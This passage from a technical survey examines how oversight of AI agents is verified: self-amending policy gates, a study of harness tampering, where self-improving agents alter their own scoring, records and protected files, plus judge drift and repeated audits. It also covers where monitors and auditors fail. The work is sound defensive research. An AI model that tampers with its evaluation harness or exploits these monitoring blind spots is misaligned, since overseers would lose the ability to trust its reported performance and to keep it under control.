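Antahkarana can also propose changes to its own policy, but only in a small vocabulary that covers policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category of action. The vocabulary has no terms for the tests, the limits on thresholds or the program that verifies changes, so an attacker who fed the system misleading evidence could still prompt a bad proposal, but not one that alters these checks.

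Nidus gives its agents more freedom. They can change the rules themselves, but each change has to satisfy the rules already in force.

| | Nidus | Antahkarana |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may change | Any part of the project file, if the result satisfies every rule | Policy rules, if the change makes them stricter and passes the tests |
| A person decides | What to build and how to structure it | Any change that makes a rule less strict |
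| No agent may change | Rules marked immutable | The tests, the limits on thresholds and the verifier |
| The system takes on trust | The program that evaluates the rules, the test runners and the authors of rule libraries | The risk score, and the match between the verified model and the real code |

In Gorinevski's test of the immutable mark, Nidus accepted a new rule with the mark, rejected a requirement that broke the rule, and then rejected an attempt to remove it. Gorinevski also writes that the total number of rules can never fall. This limit gives weak protection, since an agent could replace a strict unmarked rule with a lenient one without changing the total. It also may not always hold, because in the removal test the test copy of the project accepted the deletion of all ten rules.

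Neither system can use its gate to certify the program that runs the gate. If a fault made this program report "no violation" whatever the file contained, adding a rule that the program must work correctly would not help, because the same program would evaluate that rule and again report no violation. Gorinevski therefore treats this program as trusted and leaves it outside the guarantee.

The trusted part of Nidus can also grow. Each type of rule has an evaluator, code that returns a list of violations, or nothing if there are none. Rule libraries can add new evaluators, and Nidus checks only that these have the right form. An evaluator that always returned nothing would pass this check, so a rule can be immutable in the project file while its evaluator fails to enforce it.

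The evaluating program has to be tested on cases with known answers. For Antahkarana, Soni built a simplified model of the control ring with 291 possible states and wrote a checker that examines all of them. The checker found no state in which an action escaped the ring. Soni then gave it three deliberately broken versions of the model, and it found a violation in each, after 4, 8 and 5 steps. These versions stay in the test suite, so the tests would fail if the checker could no longer find the violations.

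This is the planted-failure method applied to the checker, and it has the same limits. It shows only that the checker recognises three known faults. The model also leaves out the code that assigns the risk scores, so an action with a wrongly low score could get a valid token. To keep the model close to the real program, Soni replays recorded runs through it and treats any mismatch as a test failure. Soni also publishes a specification in TLA+, a language that standard verification tools can read, so outsiders can check the design without Soni's checker. All the published results come from Soni's own tests, a limitation Soni acknowledges.

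### Why tightening can be automatic

Antahkarana applies a change without human approval only if the change makes the policy stricter and passes the tests. Any change that makes the policy less strict needs a person's approval. The program classifies each change by comparing the old and new policies, so mislabeling a looser rule as stricter cannot bypass approval.

The argument for the asymmetry is that the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A rule that is too strict produces unnecessary alarms or blocks harmless actions, and the people affected will probably complain. A rule that is too loose lets failures through, and nobody may notice. The asymmetry also prevents an attacker from gradually loosening the rules, which is why Marín and Chaudhary built a similar restriction into RiskGate.

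In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59 after evidence of near misses. The proposed change had to pass the earlier tests, including a set of attacks, and the system had to predict the change's effect on stored cases. The program closes any proposal whose prediction is wrong, because the error shows that the system does not understand the change well enough to make it.

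Soni reports the benefit of tuning thresholds in a separate, earlier test, which did not measure the change from 0.80 to 0.59. On three held-out sets of stored cases, the tuned gate reduced the miss rate from 50%, 58% and 67% to zero, with no false alarms before or after. Soni does not give the number of cases behind these rates, which matters because, by the rule of three, zero misses among 30 failures would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 10%.

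The absence of false alarms also means that these sets were easy to separate, since every sound case scored below the new, lower thresholds. When the scores of sound and failing runs overlap, lowering a threshold adds false alarms.

Suppose the detector in the 1,000-run example tightens itself four times. Each step catches one more violation a day and raises the false-alarm rate by five percentage points. The reviewers have time to read 65 alarms a day, which they pick at random.

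| False-alarm rate | Violations flagged | Total alarms | Violations that reviewers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 65 | 16 |
| 10% | 17 | 115 | 9.6 |
| 15% | 18 | 165 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 19 | 215 | 5.7 |
| 25% | 20 | 265 | 4.9 |

Each step catches more violations and so counts as tightening, but reviewers end up seeing fewer than a third as many as they did at first. If they read the highest-scoring alarms first, they will read the same 65 as before and find 16 violations, so the tightening neither helps nor hurts. Ranking does not help if an alarm blocks the action, because at the last step 245 sound runs a day would have to wait.

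Antahkarana has some protection against this, because a proposed policy must do better than the default on stored cases without raising more false alarms. The protection lasts only as long as the stored cases resemble live ones. If the agents take on new kinds of legitimate work that score higher, false alarms will rise, and the system cannot raise the threshold again by itself because that would loosen detection.

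A limit on the total number of alarms would fix this weakness in the rule. A tightening that produced more alarms than reviewers can read would then need approval, just as a loosening does. Soni plans to run the system in production with a false-alarm budget fixed in advance, but reports no results from this yet.

When Nidus rejects a change unnecessarily, the agent has to try again and no reviewer spends time on it, so strict rules are less of a burden. But Nidus also restricts agents whose changes it often rejects. Seven of the 25 sessions Gorinevski examined had reached the level at which an agent can no longer claim new work. A rule that rejected sound changes would push more agents to that level, and the log of rejections would make them look unreliable.

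### Tampering in agents that rewrite themselves

Some systems improve themselves without such limits on what they can edit. They rewrite their *harness*, the code that runs a language model and gives it tools. In these systems, the harness also scores new versions and chooses which to keep. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studied how often edits to the harness damage the process meant to judge them.

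They define *harness tampering* as a change that raises measured performance without a real gain in ability, or that breaks a condition the process depends on. The label ignores the model's intention, so an accidental bug can count. Wang and colleagues classify each case by where it occurs (running a version, scoring it, selecting it, recording the result, or passing material on to later versions) and by which of seven conditions it breaks:

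- a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it;
- a record matches what happened;
- a change follows the required procedure;
- the agent stays within its permitted access;
- protected files stay intact;
- each result has the right source attached;
- nothing required is missing.

A stored score that differs from the computed one, for example, is a recording fault in which the record no longer matches what happened.

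To choose an auditor, the researchers planted tampering in real harness changes. They paired each planted case with a harmless edit in the same place that seemed to have the same purpose. GPT-5.6 Luna, which they picked for its low cost, located 74.9% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. They then ran it on the published records of five systems. Four rewrite their own harness or workflow, while the fifth, ScientistOne, is a research system whose agents edit their task files.

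| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Some of the auditor's findings will be wrong. The 6.3% false-alarm rate applies to a single edit, but an iteration often contains several. If an iteration had three harmless edits as suspicious as the planted controls, the auditor would flag at least one of them 18% of the time, which is about equal to the whole rate for AFlow. With ten such edits, the figure would be 48%. The controls were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits should trigger fewer false alarms. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted cases of tampering. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of its results by hand,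 but the main text doesn't say what share of the findings in the five systems held up.

The kinds of finding differ by system. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned scoring, which Antahkarana puts out of its improver's reach. In ADAS, 42% concerned how the system ran its new versions. In AFlow, 48% involved results with the wrong source attached, and in DGM, 30% concerned recording. Protecting only the scoring code would not address many of these findings.

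Findings can also carry over from one version to the next. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Runs of at most 20 iterations accumulated few. Longer runs give both real faults and false findings more time to build up, so the totals do not show that versions with tampering were more likely to survive. But selecting the best agents did not remove these early changes, and a later repair would have to deal with everything built on top of them.

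Such a repair depends on knowing which versions descend from which. The published records for ADAS do not contain enough information to reconstruct this, so the researchers could not trace what its best agents had inherited. A self-improving system should store each version's parent and the changes made from it. When an auditor confirms a finding in one version, the team can then check every descendant for it.

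## Verifying the loop over repeated runs

After a repair, a team audits the system again and compares the new findings with the old ones. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed described a cycle of testing, fixing and rerunning, and one asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. The team can learn little from the comparison if the auditor has changed between audits.

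Park and colleagues asked 71 students to make a shopping assistant fail, once without help and once with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports. With help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the students decided which attacks had succeeded, and with help they could see the flagging agent's verdict before they decided. That agent flagged 275 of 310 turns, and on 96% of those the students recorded the same type of failure as the agent. The agents may have helped the students attack better, or they may have made the students readier to call a response a failure. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge all the conversations without knowing which students had help.

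### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest safeguard is to change either the system or the detector between two audits, but not both. If both have already changed, a team that stored its records can still separate the effects by running each detector, old and new, on the records from before and after the system changed.

In the 1,000-run example, daily alarms fell from 65 to 57. The table shows how many alarms each of the four runs would return under different explanations.

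| What changed | Old records, old detector | Old records, new detector | New records, old detector | New records, new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations fell from 20 to 9 | 65 | 65 | 57 | 57 |
| The detector's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 4.2% | 65 | 57 | 65 | 57 |
| The detector now catches 8 of 20 violations instead of 16 | 65 | 57 | 65 | 57 |
| Violations rose from 20 to 35, and the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 3% | 65 | 45 | 76 | 57 |

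In the last row the agents got much worse, but a chart of daily alarms would not show it because the new detector raises fewer false alarms. The old detector would have raised 76 alarms on the new records.

The four runs show that the detector changed, but not whether it improved. A detector that lost half its correct detections would produce the same four numbers as one that dropped some of its false alarms. Distinguishing the two requires testing on cases with known answers, such as planted failures.

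One run of each version is also too few when the detector is a language model. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots. Yorke fixed the judge's version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Rerunning the same set-up changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by about one point.

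A team that compares two versions finding by finding therefore needs to know how often the old version's findings change when it is rerun. When Yorke changed the judge's criteria to put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcomes changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns, while the total barely moved. Comparing only the totals would have missed the effect of the new criteria. Without the unchanged reruns, a comparison of individual outcomes would have overstated that effect, because some outcomes change between runs anyway.

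### Judges that change, and judges that don't

A team can freeze its own code and prompts, but the provider of a hosted judge model can update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes a check based on *anchors*, a fixed set of items that people have labelled. The current judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals, and a monitor tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. Because the anchors never change, a change in the system being judged cannot affect this gap, so any shift must come from the judge.

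The monitor has to account for continuous checking. A common practice is to run a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation, but each test is another chance for a false alarm. On streams where nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time.

Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each anchor the monitor multiplies it by

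1 + λ × (usual gap − observed gap),

where λ is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, this factor averages 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often anyone looks. For a 5% limit the stake has to reach 20, or more if the monitor tracks several criteria at once.

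A second monitor of the same kind tracks the system's scores. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the system monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the rule attributes the change to the judge. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also lowered the system's scores, the attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs. If the judge and the system change at about the same time, the rule attributes the change to the judge, so a real fault in the system can be mistaken for a measurement problem.

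When a team replaces a judge on purpose, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing the new one on anchors before it scores anything that matters. The paper distinguishes three results. If the new judge cannot tell good items from bad, the team should not use its scores. If it ranks items in a different order, the team has to rescore the old items, because no conversion formula can restore the old ranking. A simple correction is enough only if all the scores moved up or down together.

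An unchanged judge can still distort a comparison. Suppose the new agents in the 1,000-run example still break the rule 20 times a day, but in ways that the detector catches 40% of the time instead of 80%. The detector would return 57 alarms, and every run in the table would give the same number as it would if violations had fallen to 9. Anchors would not reveal the problem, since they contain none of the new agents' output.

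*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on coding agents. In the study, 35 public versions built on one simple agent program attempted the same 250 software repairs, and the projects' own tests served as the reference. Three unchanged judges accepted failed repairs more often as the agents became more capable, perhaps because a capable agent's failures look more like successes. In eight comparisons of an older version with a newer one, the judges' verdicts alone indicated an upgrade that the tests could not establish.

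Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives wrong results when error rates from one set of records do not hold for another, as with planted and natural violations. Having people label records from both versions on the same tasks avoids this problem. The judge's verdicts save little of this work, since adding them to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the uncertainty by only 5%.

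### Nine rounds on one set of specifications

Calboreanu's audit shows how these problems combine over repeated rounds. The audited system, AEGIS, is a pipeline of seven Claude agents that works through a backlog of more than 2,100 software tickets. Each agent follows its own instruction file, and an eighth file sets shared rules for handling tickets. The eight files total 7,152 lines and refer to one another in 37 places.

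In each round, one to three Claude agents checked the files against the seven-point checklist and listed inconsistencies with line numbers. Someone then fixed the inconsistencies and ran text searches to confirm each fix. The audit found 51 defects over about five weeks.

| Round | Files read together | Compared across files? | Defects | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 15 | Outdated versions, removed features, missing agents |
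| 2 | 1 | No | 8 | Outdated references and commands |
| 3 | 1–2 | Partly | 12 | Misleading explanations |
| 4 | 2–3 | Yes | 2 | Timing assumptions, field names |
| 5 | 2–3 | Yes | 8 | Settings, labels, status rules |
| 6 | 8 | Yes | 1 | An outdated entry in a change history |
| 7 | 8 | Yes | 4 | Conflicting formulas and permissions |
| 8 | 8 | Yes | 1 | Two names for one data field |
| 9 | 8 | Yes | 0 | None |

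In the first two rounds of the audit, the auditors read one file at a time, so they could not notice when one file contradicted another. All five mismatches between the data one agent writes and the data another expects turned up in rounds 4 to 8, after comparison across files became standard. In round 8, the auditors found that one agent wrote a field called "priority_score" while the next looked for "fix_priority". Calboreanu thinks this could have left the next agent sorting on an empty field without any error message.

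Calboreanu rated only these five mismatches as high severity. A team that stopped after round 3 would have fixed 35 of the 51 defects but none of the high-severity ones. These severity ratings are one person's judgment, and they agreed only moderately with those of a panel of language models that re-rated 18 of the defects.

Fixes also created defects. In round 5, someone removed a setting that turned on a fallback procedure for one agent. This made an entry in the change history wrong because it still referred to the file that the procedure had used. The auditors caught the error in round 6.

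The other ten of the 16 defects found after round 3 belonged to categories in which the auditors had already found defects, such as outdated references and misleading text. The published counts don't show whether earlier passes missed these defects, whether they were visible only across files, or whether earlier repairs introduced them.

Calboreanu used the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every round with every later one, to check whether defect counts trended downward. Among the 36 pairs from nine rounds, the later round had fewer defects in 30, more in four and the same number in two. A difference this large would be unusual if the order of the counts were random (p = 0.008).

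But nobody would expect the order to be random in an audit that removes the defects it finds. If all 51 defects had been there from the start and an unchanging auditor had found 29% of the remaining ones in each round, the counts would have been about 15, 11, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which is also a clear downward trend. The real auditor and files both changed, but the test gives a low p-value with or without those changes. Calboreanu says that the test cannot rule out other explanations.

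A quiet round could be due to chance, since each round was run only once. The nine rounds reportedly used a mix of Claude Opus and Sonnet, so a quiet round may also have had a weaker auditor. An agent that reads all eight files together may miss details that it would notice in a single file.

A better test would be to run the final checklist several times on stored copies of the files from before round 1. Any defects it found there must have been present from the start, and any it found only in later copies probably came from the edits. Calboreanu did not run a single full pass on the original files for comparison, though he recommends settling the procedure before repairs begin and repeating the pass in each round. His employer holds commercial rights in products built on AEGIS, which gives him a reason to want the audit to look successful, but he reports these gaps openly.

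### When to stop

Calboreanu stopped after one clean pass because another full round was expensive and time was limited. He recommends that others wait for two in a row. If a pass finds a given defect with probability d, and the passes are independent, the defect escapes k passes with probability

(1 − d)ᵏ.

| Chance that one pass finds the defect | Escapes one pass | Escapes two | Escapes three | Passes needed to get below 5% |
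|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 70% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34.3% | 9 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never |

These are the chances of clean passes when the defect is present. The chance that a defect remains after clean passes also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If there is initially a 50% chance that one defect remains, and each pass would find it 70% of the time, the chance falls to 23% after one clean pass, about 8% after two and under 3% after three.

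Any repair should restart the count of clean passes, because earlier passes read a different set of files and the repair may have created a new defect. A change to the checklist or the model should also restart it. A pass that finds only a few defects should not be treated as clean, since round 4 found two defects and round 5 found eight.

The rule should also count only confirmed findings. If an auditor reports a false finding in half of its passes, a sound system needs six passes on average to get two clean ones in a row. A team in a hurry may then make the auditor more lenient.

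Repeated runs don't help when a model misses the same defect every time. In Calboreanu's four-vendor test, Claude missed a defect once, and a second run would probably have caught it. Grok missed the same defect in every run, so a team using Grok alone could have had clean passes indefinitely.

An average detection rate doesn't show whether an auditor misses defects at random or misses the same ones every time. Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of finding each defect in one half of the defects on each pass, and never finds any in the other half. Its average detection rate is 45%. If every defect had that same chance of being found on each pass, 17% would escape three passes, but about 50% will. Finding the rest requires another kind of check, such as a different model, planted failures or a person reading a sample.

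Even an auditor without blind spots would show only that the files agree with one another and with the checklist. If both agents in AEGIS had used the same wrong field, the audit would have found no mismatch. Calboreanu makes the same distinction and adds that the study did not measure whether the 51 repairs made the system run better. To find out, a team would need to compare outcomes, such as the number of tickets the system handles correctly before and after the repairs.

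### More repetitions or more cases

Counting repeated runs as separate pieces of evidence can also mislead an analyst. One result in Kwon's comparison of code-review pipelines looked significant for this reason.

Kwon planted a defect in each of eight code files and had four pipelines review every file three times, for 24 results per pipeline. Three were versions of Kwon's own pipeline. In one, two AI models from different companies reviewed the file once. In the other two, the models then made a second pass to revise their lists of findings, either after seeing each other's lists or without seeing them. The fourth was an outside tool called octo.

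Kwon had replaced a faulty scoring tool, and tested the new one after it had already scored reviews from the comparison. The new scorer was a language model that judged whether each claim in a review was true. Kwon made 12 false claims by taking claims the scorer had accepted as true and changing one detail in each, such as a location or a number. Kwon then mixed in 12 unaltered claims. The scorer rejected all 12 false claims, accepted 11 of the unaltered ones, and gave no verdict on the other.

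These *positive controls* show that the scorer doesn't accept every claim. They are weaker evidence of its accuracy, because six of the false claims stated that the code was correct, and the scorer could have rejected those without reading the file. The other six are too few to rule out a high miss rate. Kwon also wrote the altered claims and had to discard a first set because their labels gave away the answers.

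A separate program searched each review for keywords to determine whether it had found the planted defect. To check that the keywords had not been fitted to the results, Kwon derived them again from the differences between the defective files and clean copies. None of the 72 verdicts on the three versions of Kwon's pipeline changed, although one of the eight files had no clean copy.

The single-pass version found the planted defect in 14 of 24 reviews. The two-pass versions found it in 18 when the models saw each other's lists and in 22 when they did not. Octo found it in 9, but it returned nothing in seven of its runs. If two pipelines were equally good, the probability of a gap at least as large as 22 against 14 would be 0.017 by Fisher's exact test, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But the test assumes 24 independent results, and the 24 reviews covered only eight files.

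| File | One pass | Two passes, lists hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +3 |
| Python 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Python 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Rust 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| TypeScript | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +1 |
| Go 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| Rust 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| Go 2 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 | +8 |

The three reviews of a file usually gave the same result. Across the four pipelines, 21 of the 32 sets of three reviews were either all hits or all misses, so a third miss adds little information once a pipeline has missed a defect twice.

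The sign test avoids this problem by treating each file as one result. The two-pass version did better on five files, worse on none and the same on three, which the test ignores. If the two versions were equally good, each of the five differences would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance that all five go the same way, in either direction, is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

Kwon's main test also uses the sizes of the differences and gives the same answer. It computes the total for all 256 ways of assigning signs to the files' differences. Only 16 of them give a total of 8 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 16/256, or 0.0625. Kwon made four such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.25. The two-pass version may still be better, but this experiment cannot establish that.

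If the two versions had differed on six files, all in the same direction, p would have been 0.031. More repetitions can reveal a small difference on a file where the versions seemed equal, but they cannot show how the versions compare on other files. By the formula for correlated auditors, if the correlation between reviews of the same file is 0.5, the 24 reviews are equivalent to 12 independent ones. Endless repetitions on the same eight files would raise that only to 16, while reviewing 16 files three times each would raise it to 24.

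Kwon calculates how many files a follow-up would need for an 80% chance of a significant result. It would need 12 files if the better version wins on 60% of them and never loses, and 25 if that version wins on only 30%.

Repetitions are still needed to measure how much a pipeline varies. The three versions of Kwon's pipeline began with identical prompts, but their first passes found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 reviews. The second pass raised the 15 to 18 and the 20 to 22. Six of the eight hits between the lowest total, 14, and the highest, 22, therefore came from the first pass, before the versions differed in any way Kwon intended.

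The gap between 15 and 20 may be due to chance, since Fisher's test gives p of about 0.19 even if all 24 reviews are treated as independent. It may also have a cause that Kwon cannot identify. The prompts match exactly, but Kwon did not record the model versions, settings or system instructions. The runs took place at different times, and Kwon kept only the last successful run for each file and repetition.

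Comparing the two passes within one run avoids much of this uncertainty, since both start from the same first-pass findings. In this comparison, the second pass kept every planted defect that the first had found, and all five of its gains were on one Python file.

### A record for the next reader

A later reader can repeat an audit, or find out why a new run produces a different result, only if the team kept enough of the original.

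| What to keep | Details | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The system, the detector's code and prompt, and the exact version of the model | Nobody can tell a better system from a changed auditor |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, output limit, tools, number of agents and files per call | Kwon cannot explain why identical prompts found 15 and 20 defects |
| Inputs | The records as the detector received them, with any labels and planted failures | The team cannot run a new detector on old cases |
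| Raw outputs | Every reply before any program processed it, including empty replies and failed runs | A rerun may give different verdicts, as Yorke found |
| Findings | A permanent identifier for each, with the person or program that confirmed it | Nobody can follow a finding from one round to the next |
| Discarded findings | The finding and the reason for dropping it | Nobody can check whether the filter removed real defects |
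| Human decisions | What the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected | An agent's draft may pass for a person's judgment |
| Stopping rule | The rule, the time of writing, every pass and every restart | A team can stop at the first convenient result |

Kwon tried to check whether the second pass had dropped any valid findings, but the models had reworded many titles and one version of the pipeline had assigned new identifiers. Kwon had to match findings by their text instead. In that version, 91% of findings survived under a stricter match and 97% under a looser one.

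Human decisions are also worth recording. In the study by Park and colleagues, students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without editing them, which the final text alone would not show. Park and colleagues recommend keeping each attack's goal, the full sequence of messages and the grounds for calling the result a failure, so that a team can rerun a successful attack as a regression test.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gives a good example of such a record. The study published all 14,882 of its judge calls, with the model identifiers, random seeds and raw replies. Before each of six stages, it also stored a digital fingerprint of the settings, prompts and analysis code, and it lists 17 later amendments. Anyone can rerun the models whose files are public. For models that only a provider can run, readers can still repeat the analysis from the saved replies after the provider withdraws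 the model.

The record should also show when a team wrote its rules. Kwon meant to fix the rules for scoring octo before seeing its results, but last saved them 4 minutes and 17 seconds after scoring began, when seven of the eight scoring batches had gone through. The two earlier versions are lost, so Kwon cannot show whether the rules changed in response to the results, and does not claim that they were fixed in advance. A team that writes its stopping rule only after the first clean pass would have the same problem.
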